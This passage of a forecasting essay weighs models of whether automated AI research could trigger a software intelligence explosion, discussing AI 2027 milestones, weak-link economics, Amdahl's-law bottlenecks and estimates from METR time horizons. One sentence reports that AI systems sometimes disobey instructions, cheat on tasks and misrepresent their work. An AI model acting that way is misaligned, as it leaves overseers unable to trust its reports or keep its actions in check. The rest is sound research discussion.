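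Davidson and Houlden include limits on how far software can improve. They guess that AI could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient after full automation, and they assume that r falls steadily as AI approaches the limit. With these assumptions, they estimate about a 60 percent chance that one year would bring at least three years of progress at the recent overall rate, and about a 20 percent chance that it would bring at least ten. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

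### The AI 2027 milestones

The AI 2027 forecast relied on r less heavily. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked how long people alone would need to get from one level of AI to the next with a fixed amount of computing power, and how much AI at each level would speed up that work. They assumed the first milestone would come in March 2027.

| Milestone | Speed of software progress, compared with people alone | Median date | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
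|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the coding in AI research as well as the best engineer | 5 times | March 2027 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the whole job as well as the best researcher | 25 times | July 2027 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best researcher | 250 times | November 2027 | 95 years |

At the first two levels, the AI must also be much faster than people and cheap enough to run in large numbers. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that superhuman coders would speed up coding about 100 times. They expect software progress to become only five times faster, because people would still have to choose the experiments, discuss the results and wait for the machines to finish. They expect progress to become 25 times faster when AI also chooses the experiments, and 250 times faster when the automated researchers have built much better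 ones.

These multipliers are mostly judgments. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note to the forecast acknowledging how heavily it relied on intuition. A commenter on the newsletter Interconnects defended the forecast's general reasoning but expected superhuman coders to bring a speed-up of about three times instead of five. Davidson and Houlden estimate, very roughly, that their model gives a 20 percent chance of a faster explosion than AI 2027's median.

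The forecasters have since revised much of this. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), they moved their forecast for the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. This change fits the turning-point view, because it leaves more of the speed-up until automation is complete. But they also became less confident that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at practically every mental task, would follow quickly. The original forecast had put the median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence at about a year. Lifland now gave a 30 percent chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of the full automation of coding, and 60 percent within three years.

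In the new model, the main source of any explosion is "research taste", the ability to choose good directions and experiments and learn from the results. If AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, progress can accelerate without further gains in coding or more chips. Some of the model's simulations go from full automation to superintelligence in months. In others, progress gradually stalls, and reaching superintelligence requires more computing power.

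Forecast dates for full automation remain unstable. In *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing one uncertain assumption in the AI Futures Model, about how fast time horizons grow, can move that date from 2028 to 2049. Even when AI 2027 was published, 2027 was not the team's median. Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that Kokotajlo's median had already moved later by then, though the whole team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

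### What AI could do and what it does

AI that could do all the research changes little until a company lets it do so. Davidson and Houlden assume that the company will, without pausing for people to understand new developments, check their safety or assess legal risks. If someone still has to approve each round of experiments, the cycle stays at ten hours even though the AI could complete it in one.

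Forecasters disagree widely about how long this step would take. One guessed about a day once AI could do 99 percent of AI research, reasoning that companies would have handed over tasks all along, so little would be left to change. A critic answered that businesses usually take about a decade to automate what they could, because employment law slows large layoffs and staff resist losing their jobs. The critic gave the example of the legal work in selling a house, which is mostly checking documents and updating databases. Software could already do this, but law firms still employ people for it.

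AI companies seem unlikely to take a decade to stop waiting for their employees' approval, since they already run the AI systems, compete on speed, and wouldn't have to dismiss anyone to make the change. But a day seems too short where mistakes are expensive. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so companies have good reason to keep people checking. The change will most likely be uneven, with small experiments running unattended long before companies let AI decide on the biggest training runs.

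Inefficiency could also delay the step. Eth and Davidson consider that the first AI able to do all AI research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million such systems would then do only as much as a few thousand experts, so a company could automate all its research and still gain little. If efficiency doubled every six months, about the recent rate by their estimate, a thousandfold improvement would take five years, though AI's own contribution to research should shorten that.

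An AI might also be able to build its successor without being a very good researcher. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark put the chance of AI research with no people involved by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent. Clark argued that most progress in AI comes from methodical engineering, with few radical ideas, so even fairly uncreative systems could improve themselves, though more slowly than inventive ones. A company with such a system might do better to keep its best people, even though it could do without them.

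### If r is below 1

If r is below 1, Good's intelligence explosion does not follow, because progress slows down even when people cause no delays. The estimates are too uncertain to rule this out. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) puts the chance that the software loop alone would keep accelerating at only about 50 percent, even without human delays.

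Full automation could still matter a lot, because removing the human limit speeds up progress whatever r is. Eth and Davidson give an example where r is 0.7 and the initial jump cuts the doubling time to one month. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but software still becomes about 30 times better in just under a year. They compare this with the yearly improvement of leading AI systems today, which comes partly from more and better chips.

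A fading loop also amplifies growth that comes from outside it. Suppose a company's new chips allow enough extra research to double software quality once. The better software lets the company run more AI workers, who add another r doublings. Those doublings lead to r² more, and so on. If research needs only AI labor, the total is 1/(1 − r) doublings, so at an r of 0.7 the company gets about 3.3 doublings instead of one.

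AI could also speed up the design and production of chips. Forethought argues that the returns from these feedback loops add to those from software, and estimates a roughly 90 percent chance that progress would accelerate with all the loops combined. But the chip loops would be slower than the software loop.

The loop's contribution therefore depends on how far r is below 1. Ho and Whitfill's estimates for fixed experimental compute imply an r between about 0.3 and 0.6. At 0.3, the loop turns one doubling into only 1.4 doublings, and most of the benefit of full automation would come from the initial jump.

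## The case that the remaining human tasks keep progress slow

Skeptics argue that AI progress will stay slow until a laboratory automates all of its research, because the remaining human tasks limit the overall pace. They add that full automation could take a long time, since the last tasks are likely to be the hardest for AI.

Suppose people still do 16 percent of the research, and halving that share takes a year. If every later halving also takes a year, people do 1 percent of the work after four years and 0.5 percent after five. If each halving takes twice as long as the one before, getting to 1 percent takes 15 years and getting to 0.5 percent takes 31.

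In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses self-driving cars as an example of how slow the last part of automation can be. Cars drove themselves across a desert in a 2005 race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. More than 20 years later, people still do most of the driving.

### Weak links in the economy

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, also of Stanford, apply this idea to the whole US economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They divide production into tasks that either people or machines can do, with σ below 1. Businesses automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply. Every task is a "weak link", meaning that if the amounts of all the other tasks were unlimited, total output would equal the output of that one task.

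The gain from automating a task comes after machines take it over, because they keep improving and people mostly don't. The switch brings no immediate gain because people and machines cost the same at that moment. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

They then calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while their existing machines improved just as fast, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have been missing. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labor and machinery don't explain. As machines get better at a fixed set of tasks, the results become cheap, businesses spend a smaller share of their money on them, and further improvement matters less. For example, a computer chip now has 50 million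 times more transistors than in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent.

The 87 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list tasks and label which ones machines did in each decade, a measurement they call heroic. If ChatGPT overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two, the advantage they can demonstrate for machines across US business nearly disappears, falling from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

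Their best-known example looks forward. Suppose machines became infinitely productive at everything software now does, and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so unlimited software would raise output by about 2 percent at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1 percent at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They also apply the formula to all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy. Unlimited cognitive work would raise output by 50 percent at σ = 0.5 and by less than 20 percent at σ = 0.3.

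These examples hold the set of automated tasks fixed. In the full simulation, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. Charles Jones's summary is that growth could explode, "but slowly". If machines keep improving as they have across US business, economic growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If every industry automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and incomes become infinite around 2060, unless some tasks always need people. In the updated version that Jones presented in May 2026, growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent instead of 10.

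In the slow simulation, growth looks the same for 75 years whether people keep 3 percent of the tasks forever or eventually lose them all, so growth statistics from those decades would not show which outcome was coming.

### From an economy to one laboratory

The weak-link argument also applies to laboratories. Charles Jones points out that although computers have become much faster, people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

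Unlimited software adds only 2 percent because software is a small part of the economy, but staff at an AI laboratory mostly write software and think about it. If the tasks AI could do without limit made up 90 percent of a laboratory's costs, the same formula at σ = 0.5 would give a tenfold gain. A laboratory also doesn't depend on the human tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect to last for decades, such as running a kindergarten, rewiring an old building or caring for a patient with dementia.

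Their simulation also assumes that ideas are made from the same goods as everything else, so a single process automates both research and the rest of the economy. An AI company in the simulation therefore can't automate its research before kindergartens are automated, though a real one might. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other (2026)* raises a related objection: in the simulation, new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. The essay concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

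Much of the slowness comes from how slowly businesses have automated tasks in the past. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, American businesses automate about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, which halves the human share in about 41 years. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2 percent, halving takes about 17 years. By Tadepalli's formula, a laboratory that reached 99 percent automation much sooner could produce up to about 720 times what the people could do alone, even at Jones and Tonetti's low σ of 0.3. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling would be 10,000 times.

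Cunningham and colleagues directly estimate the strength of the feedback loop in AI development. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. They list human labor as one factor that could weaken the loop later, if AI can help with some parts of research but not others.

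### Spending a research budget

Benjamin Jones's model of a research team's budget is closer to a laboratory's situation. In its main example, σ is 0.5 and a third of spending goes to machines. Infinitely productive machines that took over no new tasks would then make research 2.25 times as fast, compared with 1.5 times in Jones and Tonetti's formula. The first figure is higher because the team can use the money it had spent on machines to hire 50% more people. A single laboratory can do that, but a whole economy has no outside workers to hire.

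If AI can improve only half of the machine tasks, because things such as microscopes and buildings do the rest, the gain falls from 2.25 times to 1.44 times. Benjamin Jones therefore expects results to vary widely between fields. Very capable AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but the gain could be modest in drug development or particle physics, where much of the work is experiments.

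In the same model, automating the last human tasks brings a large speed-up only if the machines that replace people are much more productive for the money. If those machines were, on average, only as productive as the ones the team already had, research would again become 2.25 times as fast. If they were barely cheaper than people, there would be no gain.

### The bet against Amdahl's law

Steve Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies the skeptical argument to AI companies. Newman imagines that making a better model involves 200 activities, each at least 0.1 percent of the work. If AI becomes superhuman at 190 of them but is little help with the other ten, people still have at least 1 percent of the work to do, so progress can be at most 100 times faster.

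The AI 2027 forecasters had tried to answer this in advance. They argued that an AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of progress, even if it didn't make them any faster to run. Newman replied that AI can't make up for every slow step in this way, and that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late.

In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that the forecast's milestones already account for the weakest skill. A "superhuman AI researcher" has to be better than human researchers at whatever task would otherwise hold it back, so by the time it exists, the ten difficult activities no longer need humans. It is also supposed to work 30 times faster than people. Even if it were only as good as people at those ten activities, it would finish them in a thirtieth of the time, and the limit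 would rise from 100 times to 3,000 times.

In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman conceded the point but added that if the milestones require so much, reaching them might take longer than the forecasters thought. Newman still found the very large speed-ups hard to believe, but acknowledged that this could be a failure of intuition.

This left them disagreeing about whether AI's skills will develop at about the same time. Newman expected slower progress on messy tasks whose results are hard to check. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, expected less of a gap because a coding project that takes months also has many steps that are hard to check. He thought an AI that could handle those steps would be close to handling the rest of research. Greenblatt expected AI to become able to do nearly everything at about the same time, apart from vision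 and physical work. On that view, the last tasks are not much harder than the ones just before them, so there is no long tail of the kind skeptics expect.

The exception for physical work matters somewhat because, as another commenter noted, large training runs need technicians to replace failed chips, fix cables and lay out the network. A company can hire more technicians, but it can't make them work 100 times faster.

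Others argued that AI could find a way around a slow step. One commenter compared this to flight. Evolution takes millions of years, but humans built a flying machine 50,000 times heavier than the largest bird within 1,000 years by ignoring any method that took too long. The commenter suggested that an AI might similarly avoid experiments that take months and learn what it needs from very small models. Newman answered that finding such workarounds is itself a skill that an AI with gaps in its abilities may lack, and that better algorithms don't replace everything else that goes into a model. In terms of the formula, the commenter was arguing for a higher σ and Newman for a lower one, though neither had measurements.

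Because of bottlenecks, worse and slower researchers can reduce progress far more than better and faster ones increase it. With two equally important inputs and σ at 0.5, making one of them 100 times scarcer cuts output about 50 times, while making it 100 times more plentiful doesn't quite double it. This difference weakens a further reply, which is that better and faster researchers should speed progress up a great deal because worse and slower ones would slow it so much. The reply's example is an imagined AI company with plenty of chips but only 300 mediocre researchers, who think and write code 100 times more slowly than usual, and such a company would surely fall far behind OpenAI.

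### Losses in the loop

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI already speeds up AI research but expects this feedback loop to weaken considerably. He thinks that in hindsight, progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve.

Lambert's main reason is that the research AI can do by itself is too narrow. AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a set of test texts. But a model with a lower error is not always more useful, and the best researchers get many ideas to work together while watching many measures at once. Lambert says that in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a finished product, more than 90 percent of the challenge is in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially when the model mustn't get worse at other things. If this is right,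 a company could automate everything that gets a model to 97 percent of its final quality and still have most of the work left.

This is a practitioner's judgment, not backed by measurements. But Cunningham and colleagues think a similar case is possible, in which AI rapidly gets better at certain kinds of optimization and the self-improvement loop stalls because other improvements need something else.

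Lambert also expects more repetition and waste as companies add agents, the problem of parallel work that Trammell described for Epoch AI. And Lambert cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Both would slow research even after full automation, so they are reasons to doubt an explosion then as well as before it.

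*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D (2026)* describes how the gains could fade between models. Each new generation of AI quickly makes the improvements it is capable of. After that, its returns fall until a dollar spent on AI agents achieves no more than a dollar spent on people, and the company goes back to paying for human work. Progress then comes in jumps, one for each generation, instead of continuing to accelerate. How much this slows progress depends on how soon the next generation arrives and how many more improvements it can make.

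### New tasks

Both economic models keep the list of tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, as when farmers went from tilling by hand to using an ox and then a satellite-guided tractor. They note that when weak links limit output, adding a new essential task could easily lower it.

AI research seems likely to gain new tasks. Newman expects fields such as law and business planning to need their own methods for making training data and judging a model's answers, probably with help from experts. If AI automates half of the remaining human work each year while new tasks add 1 percent of the original workload, the human share falls from 20 percent to 11, then 6.5, then about 4, and levels off at 2 percent. The speed-up can then never exceed 50 times. If AI automated three quarters of the remaining human work each year, the share would level off at about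 1.3 percent.

A laboratory doesn't have to accept every new task, though. It will usually add one because the result is worth more than the time it takes, so progress can speed up even as the human share grows. But a company may have to follow rules and run safety checks whether or not they speed anything up.

*The Novelty Bottleneck (2026)* suggests a limit that is harder to remove. In its framework, the novel part of a task corresponds to the instructions in Amdahl's argument that have to run one after another. AI takes over the routine part and leaves the novel part to people. Research always contains something novel, so the human share would never reach zero. But this only follows if AI can't deal with novelty, and AISI already reports that AI agents propose and test their own ideas in some projects.

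### Checking what the machines produce

Checking is the other kind of work that can keep the human share from shrinking, because the amount to check grows with what the machines produce. In the earlier example, where AI did every task and people needed three minutes to review each hour's worth of work, the speed-up could not exceed 20 times. If AI produces more than people can check, the excess waits for review.

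The example assumes that people do nothing but check. If they also do a share 1 − a of the research themselves, and checking takes a fraction c of the time AI has saved them, the limit on the speed-up with infinitely fast machines is

1 / ((1 − a) + c · a)

| Research that AI does | No checking | Checking takes 1 percent | Checking takes 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 |
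| 98 percent | 50 | 34 | 14.5 |
| 99 percent | 100 | 50 | 16.8 |
| 100 percent | No limit | 100 | 20 |

If checking takes 5 percent, automating the last percent of the research raises the limit by only about a fifth.

The fraction could also grow. Pieces of work often have to fit together, and the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of pieces. Ten changes to a program form 45 pairs that might conflict, while 100 changes form 4,950. *The Novelty Bottleneck* applies a similar rule to teams of people and AI, based on software engineer Fred Brooks's observation that the effort of coordinating a team grows with the square of its size.

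Companies can reduce the human share of the work by checking only a sample, relying on automatic tests, or having a second AI review everything and pass only the doubtful tenth to people. The last method would cut the human share from 5 percent to 0.5 percent and raise the limit on the speedup to 200 times, but any mistakes the second AI missed would get through. Benjamin Jones notes that teams will add checking tasks where a single mistake can ruin the result, so AI's ability to verify its own work may determine how much of the research it can take over.

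### How large the last share is and how long it lasts

Newman's ten activities and the checking example are claims about how fast research can go while people still do a certain share of it. The self-driving car example, the slow handover in Jones and Tonetti's data and Newman's revised objection are claims about how long people will keep that share. Lambert's point about narrow research is mostly about how long, although the estimate for post-training implies that the remaining share is also large. New tasks affect both the size of the share and how long people keep it, because they stop it from shrinking and determine how large it is when it stops.

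The remaining human tasks would keep progress near today's pace only if they made up much more than 1 percent of the work, however long people kept doing them. If people kept 1 percent of the work for ten years, and σ were 0, a laboratory with fast enough machines could do 1,000 years' worth of its old research in that time. Even if progress rose only with the square root of research output, it would be ten times as fast as before. If people kept 20 percent, under the same assumptions, research could go at most five times as fast and progress a little over twice as fast.

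The hardest tasks for AI may also take people very little time. Jones and Tonetti rely on what roboticists call Moravec's paradox, that tasks easy for people tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa. If the last human task in a laboratory is a weekly decision that takes an hour, it could remain unautomated for decades and take up only a tiny part of the working time, although machines might still have to wait for it.

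The skeptical case is therefore strongest for work like checking, which can remain a sizable share of the total because it grows with the machines' output. It is weaker for tasks that are automated last only because they are difficult, particularly if the human share keeps falling as AI improves. Tadepalli assumes that each 1 percent improvement in the technology shrinks the human share by a fixed percentage. Under that assumption, progress could accelerate long before the last task is automated.

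## The case that fast partial automation is enough

Progress could also keep accelerating while people still do part of the research, provided their part shrinks fast enough. A laboratory that stays at 99 percent automation eventually reaches the limit set by its human labor, but moving to 99.5 percent and then 99.75 keeps raising that limit. If the limit rises faster than ideas get harder to find, the remaining human work never stops the acceleration, and automation doesn't have to reach any particular percentage, even 100. Chan and colleagues call the evidence for this indirect, but they think it suggests that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion.

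### Why capability and efficiency both have to improve

In most models of the feedback loop, research labor is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power. Writing better code with the same computing power counts as efficiency, because Tadepalli assumes that quality and quantity are interchangeable within a task.

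Both depend on the level of AI technology, A:

1 − a = A^(−μ)

X = c · Z · A^η

Here a is the automated share, X is AI labor, Z is the fixed stock of chips that run AI workers, and c is a constant. When the technology improves by 1 percent, AI labor grows by about η percent and the human share shrinks by about μ percent, so the human share never reaches zero.

The technology itself improves according to

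dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1 − β)

where R is research output, λ and β again measure how well researchers work in parallel and how much harder ideas get to find, and δ is a constant. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, which rises only if R^λ grows faster than A^β. But research output can't exceed either of its two caps. In the long run, the total amount of labor grows like A^η and the ceiling set by human labor grows like A^(μ/(1 − σ)). Whichever grows more slowly sets the pace, so a software intelligence explosion requires both

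λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

In an invented example, λ and β are 1 and σ is 0.5, so research output has to double each time the technology level doubles just to keep the growth rate steady. The table shows the long-run effect of each doubling of the technology level.

| Case | AI labor | Human share | Human-labor ceiling | Growth rate of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both improve fast | 2.25 times | Falls by a third | 2.25 times | Rises 13 percent |
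| Capability lags | 2.25 times | Falls by a quarter | 1.78 times | Falls 11 percent |
| Efficiency lags | 1.8 times | Falls by a third | 2.25 times | Falls 10 percent |

When capability lags behind efficiency, the company has ever more AI labor for tasks that are already cheap, but the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. Economists call this the Baumol effect. When efficiency lags behind capability, AI can do almost everything, but the company has too few AI workers. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they are the way to add researchers when the number of people and chips is fixed.

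In the first row, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the one before. If the first took a year, all the later ones together would take eight more years. The technology level would then be infinite, as in Aghion and colleagues' model of full automation, even though people would have done some of the research throughout.

### From task length to automated share

To test these conditions, Tadepalli needs to know how fast the human share is shrinking, which nobody observes directly. Favaro and Wright's catalogue of Anthropic's work comes closest to measuring this, but Anthropic published only the totals. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the system completes 50% of the time.

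The conversion assumes AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. The human share is then the fraction of research hours spent on tasks longer than the horizon. Tadepalli also assumes these long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the fraction of hours spent on tasks longer than h is proportional to h^(−k). A large k means long tasks quickly become rare.

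Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31 from the time people took on METR's tasks. Each doubling of the horizon therefore cuts the human share to 2^(−1.31), or about 40 percent, of its previous level. A laboratory at 98 percent automation would reach 99.2 percent after one doubling, 99.7 after two and 99.9 after three.

From 2023 to 2025, time horizons doubled every 131 days, so three doublings would take about 13 months. But some of that growth came from training on more chips. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of it to better software. With a fixed stock of chips, software improvements alone would take about 28 months to produce the same three doublings.

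### What the recent data imply

Each condition requires a different kind of return to research to be above 1. Efficiency returns are the same as r for fully automated research, but applied to the cost of running AI. Capability returns are the number of times the human-labor ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli estimates both returns from six inputs.

| Input | Central value | Range |
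|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 2.5 times a year | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| Growth in research staff | 2.4 times a year | 1.9 to 3.2 |
| Doubling time of the time horizon | 131 days | 107 to 161 |
| Share of horizon growth due to software | 46 percent | 31 to 71 |
| Tail of long tasks (k) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

Efficiency has grown only slightly faster than research staff, so efficiency returns are 1.07 (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52). Capability returns are 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22). At the central values, each doubling of research effort cuts the human share by about three fifths and raises the ceiling about 11-fold.

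If research effort keeps growing as it has, the human share would need to shrink by a little under 30 percent a year to meet the capability condition. Tadepalli's central values imply that software progress alone shrinks it by about 69 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti's rates were far too low to meet the condition, at 1.7 percent a year for American business and 4.2 percent for the computer industry. They estimated how much work businesses had handed over to machines, whereas Tadepalli's rate comes from what AI can do in tests. If laboratories hand over work much more slowly than AI learns to do it, the estimated capability returns are too high.

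Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence and the data are too poor to give a precise probability. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 percent of the draws, which Tadepalli considers the more robust result.

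The growth in efficiency is also the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws where efficiency grew slowest, but one occurred in 85 percent of the fifth where it grew fastest. Learning the true value of this growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent.

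The central value for efficiency returns combines four estimates that differ widely. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, which implies that efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year after adjusting for better hardware. Two estimates based on the cost of training models give similar rates. The fourth includes only improvements that help models of all sizes equally, which amount to a 2.6-fold gain over eleven years. Without the fourth estimate, efficiency returns would be about 1.26. If only the fourth were right, they would be about 0.1, too low for an explosion.

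METR (2026) was similarly uncertain in a July note on Cunningham and colleagues' paper. Its researchers wrote that the most uncertain relationship in the loop was how more capable models affect the pace of algorithmic progress, and that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### Does length stand for difficulty?

On METR's tasks, the time a human needs predicts difficulty for AI fairly well. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard each of 228 tasks was for AI. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

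Leading models are now well past that easy stretch, but the trend since 2023 includes it, since GPT-4's horizon was only about 4 minutes. That trend may therefore overstate the future pace. Even at METR's slower trend since 2019, with the horizon doubling every 196 days, the capability returns would be about 2.3.

Task length is a worse guide to whether a model will succeed in other settings. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. It also cited an OpenAI test built from paid programming jobs, in which a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed, even though price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes.

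Judgment is a more serious problem for this argument, because research depends on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. If people must keep doing some tasks, however short, the human share of research eventually stops shrinking. If such tasks made up 1 percent of all research, one doubling of the horizon would take a laboratory from 98 percent automation to 98.6 percent instead of 99.2, and no number of doublings would take it past 99. The capability condition would eventually fail, but at a σ of 0.61 the ceiling would be so high by then that progress could accelerate for a long time first.

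### Does the tail keep its shape?

The estimate of k depends on very few tasks. Tadepalli used the 96 tasks whose length METR had measured with human attempts, and only 15 of them took longer than four hours. Fitting the same curve to tasks longer than one hour gives a k of 0.52, which means each doubling of the horizon removes only 30 percent of the remaining human work. A separate set of tasks from experienced software developers gives a k of 1.87, which means each doubling removes 73 percent. After one doubling, a laboratory that had automated 98 percent of its work would reach 98.6 percent with the low value and 99.5 percent with the high one. Even the low value, by itself, would only reduce the capability returns to about 1.4.

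None of the tasks in Tadepalli's data took people longer than 18.5 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR's suite has few very long tasks and that the human times for those tasks are more often guesses. In March 2026, Cotra put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so leading models may already have time horizons longer than any task in Tadepalli's data. The tail could look different for longer tasks, because most projects that take people months involve working with others, which METR's tasks do not.

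### Levels and growth rates

The conversion estimates the level of automation much less reliably than its growth. In Tadepalli's sample, tasks longer than four hours account for 74 percent of working time. With a 12-hour horizon, the formula would therefore leave people only about 18 percent of the work. That is too optimistic, because the tasks are tidier than real research and a 50 percent success rate is often too low to hand work over. METR's January note adds that an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, which take people longer to fix.

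In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

A constant error of this kind would not change Tadepalli's result, which uses only the growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time, which measures that rate, changed by less than 10 percent in every version, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

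But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. At Tadepalli's central values, the capability condition holds unless the doubling time exceeds about 15 months. Four months of data from one company can't show whether the doubling time in real research is longer than that.

### Experimental compute

Tadepalli acknowledges that experimental compute, which the model leaves out, could be one of the biggest bottlenecks, and describes the paper as a theory of what AI labor can contribute.

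Leaving out experimental compute also biases the estimate of efficiency returns upward, as it does other estimates of r. If experimental compute gets two thirds of the weight among research inputs, total inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold. Efficiency returns then fall from 1.07 to 0.8, while capability returns are still about 2.6. The central estimate would no longer support an explosion, even with faster automation.

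### Slowing efficiency instead of capability

Tadepalli concludes that a government that wanted to prevent a software intelligence explosion should target efficiency before capability. In the model, holding efficiency returns at or below 1 rules out an explosion however many tasks AI learns to do. At the central estimate, that requires lowering efficiency returns by about 6 percent, while getting the same result through capability requires lowering capability returns by about 71 percent.

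The 6 percent figure is uncertain, since at the top of the 95 percent interval efficiency returns would have to fall by about 60 percent. A regulator would also struggle to tell whether it had succeeded, because existing estimates of efficiency growth differ by an order of magnitude. Efficiency in this model includes doing the same task better, so a cap would have to cover much of what developers and users consider ordinary improvement.

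The conclusion is also about the long run, and the near term can differ. Suppose people still do 20 percent of the research, AI labor is 1,000 times human labor and σ is 0.61. By Tadepalli's formula, doubling efficiency would raise research output by only about 6 percent, because human labor is the main limit. One doubling of the time horizon would cut the human share to 8 percent and raise output more than fivefold. At that stage, slowing capability gains would restrain progress much more than slowing efficiency gains. Slowing efficiency gains becomes the better option only once the human share is small compared with the available AI labor.

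### Loops through chips and the economy

Tadepalli keeps the stock of chips fixed, but Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) let it grow in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, which adds two kinds of feedback to the software loop. In the technological kind, AI helps design better chips, which run more AI workers to improve both chips and software. In the economic kind, AI raises output across the economy, and some of the extra income pays for more chips and research.

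Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if none is strong enough alone. In a simplified example, suppose each dollar's worth of AI labor eventually produces another 60 cents' worth through better software, 30 cents' worth through better chips and 20 cents' worth through a richer economy. Growth from any one loop would fade, but together they return $1.10 for each dollar.

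Davidson, Halperin and colleagues conclude in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that if AI took over the same fraction of tasks in every sector, including research, 13 percent would be enough for explosive growth, and 8 percent would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Hardware research matters most, because its returns have diminished much less than those of other fields. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much toward explosive growth as automating one in final goods production.

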